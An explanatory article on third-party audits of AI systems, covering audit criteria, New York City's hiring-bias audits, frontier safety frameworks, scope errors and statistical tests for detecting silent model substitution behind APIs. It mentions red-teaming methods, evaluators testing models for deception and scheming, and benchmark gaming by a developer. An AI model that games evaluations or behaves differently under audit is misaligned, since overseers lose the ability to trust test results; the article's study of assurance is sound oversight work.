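# Third-party audits of AI systems: levels of assurance, published results and what makes them meaningful

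## What a third-party AI audit is

A third-party AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by a body independent of that company. It ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. It is modeled on the financial audit, in which outside accountants inspect a firm's confidential books and publish an opinion on whether its statements are accurate. AI companies also make claims that outsiders cannot check, for instance that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, or that a chatbot will refuse to help with a biological weapon. Calls for independent checks increased in 2026, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers proposals from legislators, the executive branch and industry in the United States. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December that AI labs had agreed to hire outside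 safety auditors by the end of the month (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Three parties take part in an audit. The auditee is the company under examination, the auditor examines it, and a further group relies on the result: customers, investors, insurers, regulators, or the people whom the system affects. (The "third party" of the name is the auditor, who stands outside the dealings between a supplier and its customers.)

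An audit also has four elements: criteria, evidence, a conclusion and a report. One example is the independent "bias audit" that New York City law has required since July 2023 for automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The criteria are the conditions that the auditee must meet. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by auditors with experience under that law, includes among its criteria the disclosure of an impact ratio for every disfavoured group. An impact ratio is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group, so a tool that selects 30% of women and 40% of men has a ratio of 0.75 for women. The evidence is whatever the auditor uses to judge whether the criteria are met, such as the applicant data, the calculation and interviews with the staff who ran it. The conclusion is the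 auditor's opinion on whether the company has met each criterion. In the report, the auditor presents that opinion, with its scope and reasoning, to the people who will rely on it.

### Audits and their neighbours

People use "audit" loosely for almost any outside look at an AI system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from evaluation and verification. Evaluation is any activity that measures or describes the properties of an AI system or the organisation running it. Verification means checking whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as the computing power a company reports for a training run. An audit of a frontier developer (a company building general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability) combines evaluation and verification. With deep and secure access to non-public information, auditors verify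 the company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. A test score can therefore be evidence in an audit, but it becomes a finding only once someone has decided what score is good enough.

In red-teaming, testers gather evidence by attacking a system as a malicious user would. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes two versions. In scenario-based probing, experts check whether a model helps with steps they have specified beforehand, such as the stages of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they start from a broad aim like "make a lot of money" and explore how far the model can get. A successful attack demonstrates a weakness, but a failed one shows much less because a more skilled attacker might succeed. Brundage and colleagues write that the worst behaviour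 testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do.

After an audit reaches its conclusion, a certification body issues a certificate stating that a system or company has met a standard. This requires criteria definite enough for the system or company to pass or fail. Before it took its present name in February 2025, the AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a frontier system as safe. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still found no accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing such systems.

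Internal audits are not independent enough to count as third-party audits. A company's audit department may be somewhat separate from the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues place it below their threshold for credible assurance to outsiders. An outside auditor can still review the department's files instead of repeating every test.

Government testing is harder to classify. State institutes have knowledge of national-security threats that private testers lack, and they test partly to inform their own governments. A public agency can still conduct a full audit, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* treats the US Food and Drug Administration's inspections as a model of external audit. Whether a given government test is an audit depends on the criteria it uses and the conclusion it reaches.

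*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines "audit" more narrowly than Brundage and colleagues do, and treats it as one large part of "assurance". In this account, auditors examine a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, for failures to comply. Assurance professionals examine both the outcomes and the process that produced them, throughout the system's life, and work with the company on improvements. Brundage and colleagues use "assurance" to mean the confidence that an audit provides, and the audit itself covers governance, safety culture and later changes to the system.

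Much of this disagreement is about terminology, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that much of what they call assurance is what earlier writers called "audit". The one substantive difference is who counts as a third party. Kim and colleagues include any assessor outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition includes a company's own audit department, which Brundage and colleagues exclude.

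### One engagement, from scoping to follow-up

An audit of hiring software, for example, begins with scoping. The auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the tool does, who uses it and whether anyone has already tested it for bias. The auditor and the vendor then agree on which systems, versions and practices the audit will cover. If the scope is narrow enough, a company can technically meet a commitment while its largest risks go unexamined, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the inquiry when they find something unexpected.

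The contract sets the scope, the objectives, each side's responsibilities and the fee, which must not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues also favour pre-registration, a practice from the sciences. The auditor writes down the questions, measures and standard for success before seeing any results, so that nobody can fit them to the findings afterwards. Today, frontier evaluators and developers negotiate their contracts case by case and keep them confidential, so outsiders rarely see them.

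Next, the company gives the auditor access. For the hiring tool, this means access to documents, applicant data, the system and staff. For a frontier developer, it may also include the model's internals, training records and minutes of meetings where safety decisions were made.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* describes two ways the testing can then proceed. In a direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests. In an indirect verification, the company runs them and submits the results, and the auditor decides whether the work was sound and the evidence genuine, perhaps by watching an employee repeat the calculation. Indirect verification is cheaper for a company with many systems but gives weaker protection against rubber-stamping.

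Interviews and internal documents can change how an auditor interprets the numbers. Suppose the vendor wrote in its own risk assessment that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor checking the impact ratios needs to know this, because a ratio based on everyone the tool lists would miss the disadvantage of appearing on the second page. Kim and colleagues provide separate questions for the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers and end users, and for the communities it affects. They tried their method on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance.

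Before the report is final, the company may read a draft, point out factual errors or material omissions, and supply context that the auditor missed. The company can most easily pressure the auditor at this step, so Brundage and colleagues want its objections recorded, where appropriate in the final audit record, and want arbitration for disputes that the two sides cannot settle.

The auditor then reaches a conclusion. Under the New York criteria, this is a finding on each criterion and an overall outcome. For a frontier developer, it may be a sentence on whether the auditor agrees that the risk from the company's models is currently low, and a statement of how much confidence the work supports. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale for this confidence, the AI Assurance Levels. The full report goes to the company's board and senior executives, and outsiders usually get a summary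 or a redacted version.

During follow-up, the company acts on the auditor's recommendations or explains why it will not, and somebody watches for changes that would invalidate the audit's conclusion. A new model version or a serious incident should prompt a fresh review.

### Who does the work, and how often

Specialist evaluators do most of the private testing of frontier models. METR concentrates on whether models can carry out AI research and other long tasks by themselves, Apollo Research on deception and scheming, SecureBio on biological risks and Irregular on cybersecurity. These are small organisations. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. They estimated that the whole field of dedicated frontier safety evaluation had a few hundred full-time employees. The UK AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical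 staff and £66 million in annual funding. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has substantially fewer resources.

Accounting and certification firms came to AI after long experience of examining companies' ordinary information security under established schemes such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Some leading AI developers already buy these security examinations. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, now also sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, its chief executive, Desai (2026), criticises the White House accord for a "giant loophole", though Desai is an interested party.

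The best recent evidence on how common audits are comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses material on nine leading developers gathered up to 3 June 2026. For each company's flagship model at the time, the institute's researchers looked for an independent review of the company's own safety evaluations, the activity closest to an audit, and found no mention of one at any of the nine. Testing by outsiders before release was more common, and four companies named the testers.

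| Company and model | Outside testers named | Subjects tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Cyber capabilities, misaligned behaviour |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AI Security Institute | Deception, biology, cybersecurity |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber, manipulation |
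| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, deception, cyber, biosecurity |

Of the other five, Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such testing, and the researchers found no details in public documents for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Those four may still have been reviewed, but outsiders cannot rely on an audit they don't know about.

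Not all work by outside testers is auditing. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts outside work into three functions: confirming the company's own evaluations, testing its claims with independent methods, and supplementing its staff with expertise it lacks. Assessors who supplement staff are helping with the company's work, not auditing it. Some of Meta's biosecurity engagements, which included threat modelling and the design of experiments, seem to fall at least partly into this third category.

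A few reviews have come closer to an audit. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, examining the company's methods, test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels, though several METR staff are co-authors of their paper. They also write that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist". These statements seem slightly at odds, but they probably mean that isolated reviews have reached the lowest level, while regular auditing with deep access and settled standards has not begun.

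### Four borderline cases

A researcher who probes a public chatbot is usually fully independent of the company and may publish a report with a clear conclusion, but has no evidence from inside the company. The researcher sees only outputs, and a provider may switch to a weaker version of the model under heavy load without telling anyone. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* follows the common view that outside scrutiny without adequate access is not an audit, even though scholars often cite such investigations as exemplary audits. Outputs may be enough evidence for a narrow claim about what the public product does on a given day, but they cannot support a conclusion about the company's safeguards or practices.

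Labs that test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, have ample expertise but lack independence. Each lab has reason to be harsh because the two compete, but also reason to be lenient because its own models will be tested next. Unless the labs agree on a standard beforehand, they also lack criteria for judging the results. Brundage and colleagues list the exchange as a promising development but do not call it an audit.

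A consultant reviewing controls it helped design also lacks independence, because it is judging its own work, even though all four elements may be in place and the report may look just like an audit report. New York's rules bar anyone who took part in using, developing or distributing a hiring tool from auditing it, and Brundage and colleagues ask audit firms to keep assurance strictly separate from consulting.

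A government institute that tests a model before release is independent of the company and often gets better access than private testers. For Claude Opus 4.7, the UK AI Security Institute received unreleased versions of the model and, for its work on misalignment, the model's full written reasoning. But such a test typically has no criteria that the model must meet, so it can't conclude whether the model met them. The report may also be partial or absent. Anthropic published its own summary of the institute's main findings, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators, including government ones, prefer to keep their full results private. The test would be an audit if the institute used published thresholds and issued its own finding on whether the model stayed below them.

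## The criteria an AI system is audited against

Suppose a hiring tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, which gives women an impact ratio of 28/40, or 0.70. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on the auditor's criteria. If the vendor has only pledged to "monitor for bias", the ratio breaks no promise. It also satisfies New York City's hiring law as long as the employer publishes it. US federal agencies, however, use a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group, so under that rule the tool needs investigating. An auditor relying on its own judgement might first want to know whether the tool's scores predict job performance.

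### Where criteria come from

The easiest criteria to obtain are the company's own commitments. Frontier developers mostly publish these in safety frameworks, policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Such commitments fit the company's actual systems, and the company can hardly call them unreasonable. But the company can rewrite them, and two companies that have each kept their commitments may have met very different standards.

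A law applies equally to every company it covers, and a regulator can punish a breach. Legislators can also demand more than any company would volunteer. But they often require only a procedure or a disclosure, because they can't agree on what result to require or don't know enough to set one.

Standards bodies write a third kind of criteria. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. It requires them to assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, check their own work and keep improving it. A certificate is evidence that a company has a process for managing AI risk, but not that any particular model is safe, since the company decides how much risk it will accept. A technical standard can go further by specifying a test and the score a system must reach.

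Finally, auditors can use their own judgement of what is safe. This lets them act on a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But it also makes the result hard to predict or compare, and a company that dislikes the conclusion can dismiss it as one firm's opinion. Most audits need some judgement anyway, because auditors have to interpret words like "adequate" and "low risk".

### Compliance and safety

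In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company did what the criteria require, while in a safety audit, the auditor judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company can pass a compliance audit with a dangerous system if the criteria are too weak or don't cover the danger.

Suppose a developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model scores above a threshold. The auditor confirms that the developer ran the test and that the model scored below the threshold, so the developer has complied. But the model may still be useful to an attacker if the threshold is too high, or it may be dangerous in a way the policy doesn't mention, such as being able to break into computer networks. Conversely, an employer that posts its bias audit a week late has broken New York's law even if its hiring tool is fair.

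A safety audit needs a risk tolerance to audit against. This is the maximum acceptable risk, stated for instance as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies on how well they define their risk tolerance, and all twelve got less than 25%. If a company hasn't stated a tolerance, the auditor has to choose one. This is awkward for a private auditor, because how much risk the public should bear is a political question as well as a technical one.

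### Auditing a company against its own policy

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk-management group SaferAI, took 65 criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving firm commitments higher scores than statements of what the company "may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework combining the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could have made their frameworks much better by adopting provisions that others already had.

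These scores rate documents, so a company with strong private practices but a thin policy would score badly, and one that published good promises and ignored them would score well. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so 34% doesn't mean "a third safe". Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%, so there is reason for some caution about that score.

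For an auditor, the wording matters more than the totals. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. If a company's policy is that it "may consider" a pause when a model becomes dangerous, it complies whether it pauses or decides not to, and arguably even if it never discusses a pause. An auditor could honestly report "no breach" in all three cases, which would mislead a reader who saw only that the company had complied with its safety framework. Several companies also measured their risk relative to competitors. If every company did this, the whole industry could become more dangerous while they all stayed compliant.

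xAI's model Grok 4 illustrates how much depends on the text. xAI released it in July 2025 without a model card (the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results), although its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. That commitment was definite enough for outsiders to notice the failure. xAI's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, released in August, no longer contained those thresholds. An auditor using the draft would have had something to report, and an auditor using the final version would not.

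Legal penalties may make this worse by giving developers' lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will" in a framework. Under California's SB-53, large frontier developers must publish a framework and face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping commitments vague, because nobody knows exactly what the next model will be able to do, and a company that commits too early may have to follow a bad plan. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic, and point out that an auditor can make up for weak public commitments by verifying what the company does. To do that, the auditor has to describe the practices it found as well as report whether the company complied. It should also pre-register how it interprets each vague commitment, and report a commitment as untestable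 if no reasonable interpretation would allow the company to fail it.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using a hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have already posted a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios from each group's selection rate if the tool selects candidates, or from the share of each group that scores above the median if the tool scores them. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability.

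The law sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.70 complies by publishing that figure, and the same would be true of a ratio of 0.20. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites complaints about employers that skipped the audit, the summary or the required notices to candidates, but does not list a low ratio as grounds for complaint. A low ratio could still cause legal problems under other discrimination laws, where the 0.8 benchmark, known as the four-fifths rule, carries some weight.

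Even that benchmark needs more than a ratio. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, follow federal guidance in also requiring that the difference be statistically significant. They calculate

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z beyond 1.96 in either direction would rarely arise by chance. With 100 men and 100 women, selection rates of 40% and 28% give a z of 1.79, which is not enough. With 200 of each, they give 2.53, which is. The ratio is 0.70 both times, but only the larger sample counts as adverse impact under the combined test.

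#### Who decides whether the law applies

Employers initially decide whether their hiring software needs an audit under New York City's rules. The rules, issued by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that ranks candidates by the software's score therefore needs an audit, but one that gives the same software's score and an interview equal weight does not. Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives the score.

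*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined the early results. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One employer had chosen not to use its automated tools for New York jobs.

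These findings don't show that 95% of these employers were breaking the law. Some may have used no automated tool, or one that fell outside the definition, and others may have done an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but can't tell whether the rest are violating anything. This problem comes from the criteria, because a rule that depends on how an employer privately weighs a score is very hard for anyone else to check. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or shops.

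#### What the published audits contained

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. These figures are more compatible than they look, because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each, so if 2.3% of ratios are low and fall at random, about half of the reports will include at least one. In both samples, employers with embarrassing results may not have published them.

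Gerchick and colleagues also found that auditors applied the formula differently. No ratio can exceed 1 if the auditor always divides by the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible for comparison. The data also varied. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too little of its own, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which are about the same for all groups regardless of how the real tool scores them.

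Missing data is a bigger problem, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose 100 women applied and the tool selected 28, but another 50 applicants are of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 28/150, or 19%. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the rate would be 78/150, or 52%. With the men's rate held at 40%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.47 to 1.30. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for results that some vendors presented as proof of fairness. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most of the demographic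 data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

The New York rules also let auditors pool data from different jobs and employers. Bommasani and colleagues tested what pooling can hide, using about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions, all screened by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined positions separately and corrected for the number of tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana gives a simple example of how this happens, in which a model favours a group for warehouse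 jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and the two errors cancel out in the average. The applications predate the law, so these results don't measure how the law has worked, but they do show that an auditor can calculate a ratio correctly and still miss discrimination in particular jobs.

#### Enforcement since 2025

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that judged DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed what 32 companies had posted and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential issues. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached DCWP, a serious failure because the agency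 relied on complaints. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

Enforcement appears to be getting tougher in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the DCWP has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Law firms have a commercial interest in such warnings, but the extra resources are real. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits and more complete ones. It would do little about poor audit results, because an employer could still comply by publishing them.

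### How precise criteria should be

The best argument for precise criteria is that they make results comparable. A job seeker or a corporate buyer can compare two tools only if the auditors measured the same thing in the same way. New York prescribed a formula, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that it left auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some audit providers worried that this freedom would let bad actors cherry-pick data.

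Precise criteria also help to settle who is liable when an audit turns out to be wrong, because a careful auditor can show that it followed them and a customer who relied on a careless audit can show that the auditor didn't. If the criteria are vague, a court has to decide afterwards what a competent auditor would have done. An auditor facing that uncertainty is likely to charge more, hedge its conclusion or turn down the work.

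The usual objection to precise criteria is that they encourage box-ticking. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing company, Eticas.ai, adapted from its own broader method to run the law's minimum tests. Automation makes audits cheaper and more consistent, but an employer that only wants to comply now has little reason to pay for the broader method. The minimum tests may also measure the wrong thing. One submission in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that fairness can't be reduced to an impact ratio and that auditors must also consider whether the scores are valid. This seems right, since a tool that chose candidates by tossing a coin would have ratios close to 1 and would be useless for hiring.

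Precise criteria also go out of date. A threshold suited to one generation of frontier models may be far too lenient or too strict for the next. Even the four-fifths rule, which dates from the 1970s, now has an uncertain future. It is part of US civil rights law on disparate impact, which covers practices that disadvantage a group whatever the employer intended. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that the Trump administration is attacking that protection. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces it.

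New York's experience mostly supports precise criteria, because the worst problems arose where the rules left open which tools the law covers, whose data the auditor uses and whether different jobs go into one average. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) likewise suggests that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Tighter drafting could have fixed those problems, but it wouldn't have made the impact ratio a full measure of fairness. Better criteria would define the measurement exactly, state the minimum acceptable result and include a review date. They would also require auditors to report any serious danger they find, even if no criterion covers it.

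## Which systems a finding covers and how long it holds

An audit covers particular systems, versions and practices over particular dates. Suppose an auditor concludes in March that a chatbot refuses to help with biological weapons. A hospital that buys the chatbot in September needs to know whether the auditor tested the same model with the same filters, and what the company has changed since. If the report leaves this out, the hospital can't tell whether the conclusion applies to its version.

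An audit can cover a model, a system or a company. A model is the trained network, including the numbers it learned in training (its weights). A system is a model plus everything the developer puts around it, such as filters, tools like web search, and the system prompt (standing instructions that users don't normally see). A company has many models and systems, along with the hardware, staff and decision procedures behind them.

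A finding has to name the exact version of the system it covers. "GPT-5" is a product line, while "gpt-5-2025-08-07" is one dated release. How long a period it covers depends on the type of finding. A test result covers the days of the test, but a finding that staff followed the release procedure can cover a whole year.

### Four abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that someone reaches by treating a part as if it were the whole. The finding about the part may itself be correct. They describe four ways this happens.

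*Portfolio blindness* means auditing only the most visible or best-behaved product. A developer might run a well-controlled public chatbot and an internal coding agent that uses a newer model and can change the company's own software. A good audit result for the chatbot would provide no evidence about the agent.

*Configuration drift* means that settings change after the audit while the model stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with a modified system prompt on three occasions in 2025. Rogue employees reportedly caused two of the changes and a bad update caused the other. An audit done the week before any of these changes would have described a system with different instructions.

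*Non-compositional safety* means that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. A model may refuse to write a malicious program, and a tool for running code may be harmless by itself, but an agent that combines them could carry out the same attack in small steps that each look innocent. Strong controls can also make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

*Boundary mismatch* means that a company secures its product well but its secrets poorly. A developer may protect its public service with logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring, but store the model's weights on a poorly defended server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those protections. Thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier developers.

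### Should the audit cover the whole company?

Brundage and colleagues conclude from these errors that the company is the most important unit. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People rely on an audit of a frontier developer to learn how much risk its activities create, including activities it hasn't announced.
2. That risk depends on how the company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance interact.
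3. Much of this is confidential and changes quickly, and auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to see.
4. A correct finding about one product can therefore be badly misleading about the company.
5. Auditors should therefore examine the company as a whole, and relate any narrower finding to it.

The premise about interaction is the best supported, since poorly secured weights can make every product filter irrelevant. The premise about what people want from an audit holds less generally. A government worried about catastrophic misuse needs to know about the whole company, but the hospital mostly needs to know about one chatbot. The hospital still has some interest in governance, because it depends on the company to report later changes.

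One objection to auditing a whole company is the cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that auditing one system for a few weeks or months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, while continuous access to a whole company could cost several million dollars a year. They also consider an audit with full access to all of a company's activities very difficult at present. There is also no standard method for combining evidence about models, hardware and governance into a single assessment of a company's risk.

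A company-wide conclusion can also hide differences between the auditor's findings. An auditor might conclude that "the company manages its risks adequately" when the company has excellent protection for its model weights but one dangerous product. New York's pooled impact ratios could similarly hide discrimination in particular jobs. Auditors can avoid this problem by publishing a finding for each important system and practice alongside the overall opinion.

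The argument supports not treating a product audit as a judgment of the company more strongly than it supports requiring every audit to cover the company. A narrow audit is still useful to a buyer if it states its scope honestly. Brundage and colleagues allow such audits, provided auditors explain how the part they audited relates to the whole.

### Llama 4 and the version that people could use

Even a narrow finding does not hold for the system in use if the auditor tested a different version. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it submitted a variant customised to appeal to human voters, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The variant quickly took second place with a score of 1417, above OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*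 (2025). The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the variant gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the released model, it ranked around 32nd, below several older rivals, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta's announcement attributed the LMArena score to an "experimental chat version". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and LMArena changed its policies. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The votes may well have measured the experimental variant accurately, but it was a mistake to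 attach the result to another model with nearly the same name.

Choosing among variants creates a further problem. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard in the run-up to the release, and that developers did not have to publish every score. Suppose all 27 were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points. The best of them would then score about 20 points too high on average, through luck alone. (Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes with Meta.)

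An auditor can prevent such mix-ups by recording exactly which version it tested, but outsiders need a way to match that record to the product. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) looked for one in the public documents and APIs (the interfaces through which other software sends requests to a model) of nine AI providers. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that it had evaluated, but some of its danger scores were the highest from several internal versions. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without stating which dated releases these were.

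A model can change a good deal while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Better labels are feasible, and the hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the deployment's files that changes whenever they do. Customers still have to trust that the host is running those files.

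### Testing which model is answering

Auditors can check statistically whether a provider is serving the model it declared. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) frames this as a test of the hypothesis that the served model behaves identically to the declared one. This is difficult because a model's answers vary randomly, and a dishonest provider may send only some requests to a cheaper model.

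The cheapest methods look for changes since an earlier date. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" repeatedly and record the log probabilities (logarithms of the model's probabilities) of the likeliest first tokens of its reply. A token is a word or a piece of one. They average these values for each token in an earlier and a later batch, and calculate

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

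where n is the number of different tokens and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for token i. They then shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times. If the shuffled groups rarely give an S as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

This test can detect a single step of further training, and running it hourly costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint (one model as served by one provider). The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, counting only large jumps in S. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, and the test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on a large API marketplace returned them.

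In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. They search for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply, because even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. They used up to five such prompts per endpoint, collected three replies to each every day, and found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One provider confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter model to a different model twice that size.

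Neither method shows that the provider was serving the right model to begin with. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses that question for an auditor who has the claimed model's weights. The auditor runs each reply through the claimed model and calculates

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t (minus the log of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprisal the model would produce at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. A large z means that the claimed model would be unlikely to write that reply. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts for a common shift. It then counts the replies with z above 3 and compares the count with a limit set from simulated audits of honest providers.

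With 200 requests, the test in *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including the rank-based one, detected no substitutions in the settings used for comparison. But in one setting, where an older release of the same model family wrote a quarter of the replies, the *API-TAIL* test detected it only 7% of the time.

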